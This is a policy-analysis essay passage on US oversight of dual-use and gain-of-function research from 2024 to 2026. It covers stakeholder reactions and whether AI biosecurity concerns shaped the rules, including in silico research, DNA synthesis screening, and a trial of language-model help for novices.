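Both camps mostly liked the policy. In the New York Times, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quoted Inglesby calling it "a big and important step forward." Lipsitch gave it an A minus, marking it down for how little the government would disclose about the research it reviewed. Gronvall was "cautiously optimistic." Anice Lowen, an Emory virologist who had warned NSABB that wider review would slow pandemic research, called the scope reasonable, though she still expected more reviews and some delay. Allen Segal, a senior ASM official, told Science that the policy seemed to strike a good balance.

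Lowen was relieved that OSTP had not created a new review body, such as the independent agency that some advocates of stricter safety rules had wanted. Harvard Chan School's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024) describes a July essay for the New York Times in which Lipsitch, Inglesby and Inglesby's colleague Anita Cicero asked Congress to extend the policy to all research on PEPPs, whoever funded it. They considered the policy the clearest set of rules in the world for this kind of science.

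Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, was much less impressed. In *New USG DURC policy*, he welcomed the focus on an experiment's outcome but objected that HHS would judge whether research it funded threatened national security. He wanted independent oversight and a law covering private laboratories. He also thought it pointless to ask investigators to weigh risks against benefits, because in his view Fouchier's and Kawaoka's bird flu studies had already failed that test. According to a risk assessment that the government commissioned in 2015, results from animal models might not apply to human disease.

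House Republicans were also dissatisfied. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024), said the policy made only modest changes and left researchers to police themselves. Researchers policed themselves only in the first step of the process, before the federal review. Her call for independent oversight was more convincing, because the panel for Category 2 projects belonged to the same department as the funding agency.

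Some members of Congress wanted to put tighter controls into law. *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by supporters, described a bill from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters under which grantees who broke their terms could lose federal funding. A Senate committee had approved the bill 11 to 2.

### Reactions to the 2026 replacement

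The consensus did not last. When President Trump ordered a new policy in May 2025, Lipsitch cautiously supported it, according to the Harvard Chan School, while other experts called the wording vague and too broad. By July, NIH had suspended dozens of grants. ASM (2025) then led 40 organizations in a letter to NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, warning that the suspensions would hold back treatments and diagnostics for infectious diseases.

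Bhattacharya presented the 2026 policy as fulfilling a promise to Congress. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Bhattacharya also argued that funding agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work. This only partly answers the complaint that Wain-Hobson and McMorris Rodgers made in 2024, because the agencies still make the final decision.

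Lipsitch, who had moved to Stanford, did not welcome the ban as a victory. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies might apply the policy in ways that were "too permissive" or "too restrictive." Gronvall thought its purpose was to discourage anything to do with infectious diseases. That claim about motive is harder to assess than her practical objection, which is that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, and do it for that reason. Because the 2026 policy can punish unexpected results, it is likely to deter some harmless experiments too.

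ASM reversed its position. Segal saw a good balance in 2024, but ASM (2026) objected to broad definitions, heavy penalties and an unclear line between banned research and research that agencies could fund after review. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal credited the policy as a step toward holding other countries to US standards, but said that in the US the money should go into safer facilities and training.

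The projects already on hold give the critics some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Science's full report, puts their number at 40. NIH had suspended all of them in 2025 and planned to keep them on hold. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. The 2024 policy had left the tuberculosis bacterium out of Category 1. Other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using pathogens directly.

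## Did the risk from AI help to justify the policy?

The documents give little evidence that worry about AI helped to justify the 2024 policy. OSTP released the policy six months after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI, when officials worried that AI could help people make biological weapons. But OSTP did not use AI as an argument for restricting laboratory work. It considered making institutions review certain computer models and datasets, then decided only to encourage this.

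### From NSABB's advice to Question 6

In silico research is research done on computers, including the use of AI models to predict or design biological sequences. The DURC and P3CO rules did not cover it. According to NSABB's minutes from January 2023, a draft by its working group on the DURC rules described review of modeling and bioinformatics as "currently not recommended." The draft called for investigators to be aware of the risks and for continued assessment. NSABB members debated surveillance, vaccines and the burden on institutions, but the minutes record no discussion of this recommendation.

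The final report seems to have kept the advice. Before the vote, NIH's Lyric Jorgenson told members that later edits would not change the spirit and intent of the recommendations. OSTP summarized the final version, recommendation 10.2, as a call for continued assessment that "must inform future evaluations" of the rules' scope. The summary doesn't include a date for the next evaluation or a test for when a model would be dangerous enough to need review.

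Within six months, OSTP returned to the subject in its September 2023 request for information. In Question 6, it asked whether some in silico research should require risk assessment and review. OSTP suggested covering work to develop models that "directly enable the predictive design" of an enhanced or novel pathogen or toxin that someone could then build. It also suggested covering work to assemble datasets that link genetic or protein sequences to pathogenic functions measured in experiments, if the data were good enough to develop such a model.

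The word "directly" would probably have excluded most biological software, including general tools for predicting protein shapes. The dataset clause could have covered more, because the measurements come from laboratories. A team might run many modest experiments, none of which made a dangerous virus, and still need review because the combined results could train a design model. This was the only proposal in the drafting that would have made computational risk a reason to review the products of laboratory work. OSTP never used the term "artificial intelligence" in the notice, although many such models are AI systems.

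### The replies in 2023

The Institute for Progress supported the category of design models. It said that researchers had recently used a single neural network to model many kinds of biomolecular assemblies, and that large language models were making biological design tools accessible to more people. It wanted the policy to specify which tools needed limits on public access, such as algorithms for predicting a pathogen's virulence or transmissibility. It also questioned whether developers should keep releasing the most advanced design tools as open source, and proposed an NSABB study or a regular workshop on safeguards.

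Those are arguments for controlling software. The institute cited AI in discussing laboratory rules only when it supported ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine research. It listed the spread of AI tools, along with the growing number of high-containment laboratories, as a reason to expect more risk from laboratory accidents. More laboratories create more chances for an accident, but the institute did not explain how AI would add to them. It may have expected AI to encourage more people to try ambitious experiments. The institute mentioned misuse, which would have been a more natural argument, in its introduction but did not connect it to the exclusions.

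Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also supported ending the exclusions, for reasons unrelated to AI. Its reply, *RFI Response* (Batalis, 2023), drew on a review of nearly 500 publications on gain- and loss-of-function research, almost a third of which reported both kinds of outcome. Batalis argued that exempting a study because of its purpose leaves a gap in oversight, since researchers often cannot know the result beforehand. She did not answer Question 6, although CSET specializes in AI as well as biotechnology.

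The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a public-private partnership, warned in *Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight of Dual Use Research* (2023) against turning the new policy into a catch-all for biosafety and biosecurity. Some members wanted to judge an organism by how closely it resembled a select agent, whatever its species, but EBRC thought that current science could not support such a standard. A model that could predict danger from a sequence might help reviewers apply that standard, but it would also be close to what OSTP was thinking of controlling.

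### One mention of AI

The U.S. Government mentions AI only once in the final policy, in section 6.2.2. There it encourages institutions to oversee in silico research that could lead to models "directly enabling the design" of a PEPP or a new biological agent or toxin, whoever funds the work. Institutions should weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the work should go ahead, and plan how to share the results and any related datasets, but all of this is voluntary. OSTP kept its description of dangerous models from Question 6 but dropped the idea of requiring review, and it no longer treated creating a dataset as a separate trigger.

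The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) states that the policy "does not cover in silico research," such as tools that predict which genetic changes would make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at escaping antibodies. Developers of such tools could choose to assess the potential for misuse with the policy's questions, then publish all, some or none of their work. OSTP did not explain why it made this assessment voluntary, but part of the reason may be that best practices were still under development, as the guidance acknowledges.

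OSTP defined DURC by the harm that knowledge could do, and its definition of the life sciences included bioinformatics, so a design model could be DURC. But research fell under Category 1 only if it also involved a listed agent or toxin. A university could therefore conclude that a model was DURC and still have no duty to review it.

### The reasons OSTP gave

The policy's statement of purpose cites the National Biodefense Strategy, the 2023 appropriations act and a presidential memorandum on biological threats. The background section discusses accidents, misuse and a decade of experience with the earlier rules. It also refers to "rapid advances in science and technology" that bring benefits but pose new risks.

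That last phrase is the best evidence that AI was part of the case for the policy. It could include AI, but it could just as well mean gene editing or cheaper DNA synthesis, and OSTP did not specify. When the U.S. Government explains in the implementation guidance why it issued the policy, it cites wider scope, consistent oversight and clearer responsibilities, but not AI.

The policy is also unlikely to have started from concern about AI, because HHS asked NSABB to review the rules in January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to NIH's page *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board's later charge included reconsidering the definition of DURC in light of biology's "convergence with other scientific disciplines." That could cover computing, but it was one item in a long review of rules that critics already considered too narrow and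 too vague.

OSTP based its decision about department-level review on the organism an experiment might create, not on the value of the results to an AI model. The U.S. Government excluded studies of how viruses bind to human receptors, and some studies of pseudotyped viruses, from this review. Pseudotyped viruses carry a protein from one virus on the body of another, and researchers can build them so that they cannot keep spreading. Such experiments can show how a change in a protein affects what it does without making a dangerous pathogen. If OSTP had wanted to restrict laboratory work to keep training data from AI developers, it would have needed to cover safe experiments like these that produce useful data.

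### Where the government dealt with AI

The government addressed AI and biology more directly in other measures. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required agencies to study how AI might increase biological threats and how it might help counter them. It also required OSTP to develop a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Researchers can order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, so screening can catch a dangerous sequence before the company makes it.

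OSTP released the screening framework in April 2024, about a week before the policy on DURC and PEPPs. In it, OSTP asked companies to check orders for sequences of concern and verify that customers were legitimate. Federal funding terms would require researchers to buy from companies that followed the framework. The U.S. Government's implementation guidance for the laboratory policy lists the framework, but not the AI order, among its referenced documents. The two sets of rules overlap in one of the guidance's examples of Category 1 risks, which is altering a pathogen's genetic sequence so that the sequence still works but screening tools no longer recognize it.

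Screening is a more direct response to AI design than laboratory review is, since a design does no biological harm until someone builds it. Screening also applies to buyers who would never submit a grant proposal. But its success depends on how many companies take part and whether their software can recognize unfamiliar designs.

Officials still treated AI as a separate, unresolved problem after May 2024. That October, they asked the public about the risks of protein design tools, viral vector design tools and similar systems in a federal notice, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). The notice cited the 2024 policy for the concept of dual use biological research, so officials took at least some of their vocabulary for discussing AI from the policy.

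NSABB also received the kind of assignment that the Institute for Progress had proposed. According to NIH, the board was asked to find ways to identify and reduce risks from in silico research, biological design tools and datasets. The options to explore include testing what AI models can do, building safeguards into their user interfaces, and checking who uses them. NSABB's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (2025) names 12 people, including computer scientists and three people who were on the board for the earlier review (Karmella Haynes, London and Levinson). NIH's page lists no report from the group.

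In April 2025, a month before the policy was due to take effect, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop on how researchers should publish computational studies with dual use risks. They had developed the project after the 2024 policy called attention to the need for voluntary guidance. At the time of the workshop, they described existing DURC and PEPP rules as focused on physical laboratory work and of little help in judging the products of computational research. This gap would be surprising if concern about AI had shaped the rules.

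### Whether AI could justify laboratory limits anyway

OSTP's reasons do not settle whether AI makes laboratory restrictions more important. A plausible argument that it does is that design models learn from examples, and experiments that enhance pathogens can provide especially useful ones by linking a change in sequence to a measured change in behavior. If researchers do fewer of these experiments, model developers have less of this data for training.

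The National Academies' 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which the AI order had called for, gives this argument some support. It found that some models could predict specific traits, such as whether particular viral variants would escape antibodies. They were much worse at predicting virulence and transmissibility, which depend on many interactions between a virus and its host. One reason was a shortage of good data. This was reassuring about the tools of that time, but it implied that better data could make later tools more dangerous.

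Progress may not be simple, however. One study in the review that Batalis used produced a virus that replicated more efficiently in cell culture but was less harmful to mice. A model trained only on the cell culture result could easily rate a weaker virus as more dangerous. Predicting effects in people adds more uncertainty.

Even if data are the main obstacle, stopping experiments is a crude way to control access to them. It doesn't restrict results that are already public, and it deprives vaccine and drug developers of knowledge they could use. Some researchers have instead proposed sorting pathogen data into tiers by how much each type would add to dangerous AI capabilities, with stricter access controls for the higher tiers. They present the tiers as hypotheses that still need testing. The proposal resembles the dataset clause in Question 6, but it would control who could use the data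 after the experiment.

AI might also help more people to act on published research. With a capable AI assistant, a novice might be able to use a method that once required years of training, which would make publication riskier. The definition of DURC depends on what someone could do with the results "based on current understanding," so a review committee could take better AI into account without any change to the text.

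*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this idea in a randomized trial of 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The models OSTP knew about in May 2024 were older and weaker, so the trial counts against any claim that AI had made advanced methods easy for beginners by then.

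The trial is a poor guide to the risk in late 2026. AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and a study of 153 people can miss a modest effect. Its participants were also novices using language models. A trained biologist might benefit more, and a specialized design tool might help with a different part of the work.

### The choice in the 2026 replacement

OSTP revisited how to treat computational work in the 2026 U.S. Government policy. The policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even when scientists use models to design novel forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern. But it does apply when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent from computational research and that work would meet the definition of dangerous or potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

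A federally funded team in the United States could train a model to predict which mutations would help a virus escape immunity. The policy would not prohibit the model or its use to design a new virus. The funding ban would apply to the team's proposal to make that virus if its escape or misuse could seriously harm society, because the experiment would seek one of the seven listed outcomes. A team in a country of concern could not get federal money even for the modeling, regardless of the model's risk.

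The team in the United States would still have to attest to the status of its work like any other applicant, because the U.S. Government includes bioinformatics in its definition of life sciences research. Investigators must consider informational risks as well as biological ones. But dangerous gain-of-function research has to be research "with a biological agent," so a model alone would normally not count.

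The new policy is less demanding of universities than the old one in one respect. It no longer encourages institutions to review risky models themselves, as section 6.2.2 did. Instead, OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy sets no deadline for the group and gives it no power to stop a project or restrict a model.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line at construction. Reviewers can identify a plan to build a virus more easily than they can judge what a model might enable, and many of the same models help to develop vaccines. But the funding ban only stops people who need federal money to build what they design. It would not apply to someone who uses a published model and pays for the work privately, which makes DNA screening more important. In the May 2025 order that led to the 2026 policy, President Trump also told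 OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework.
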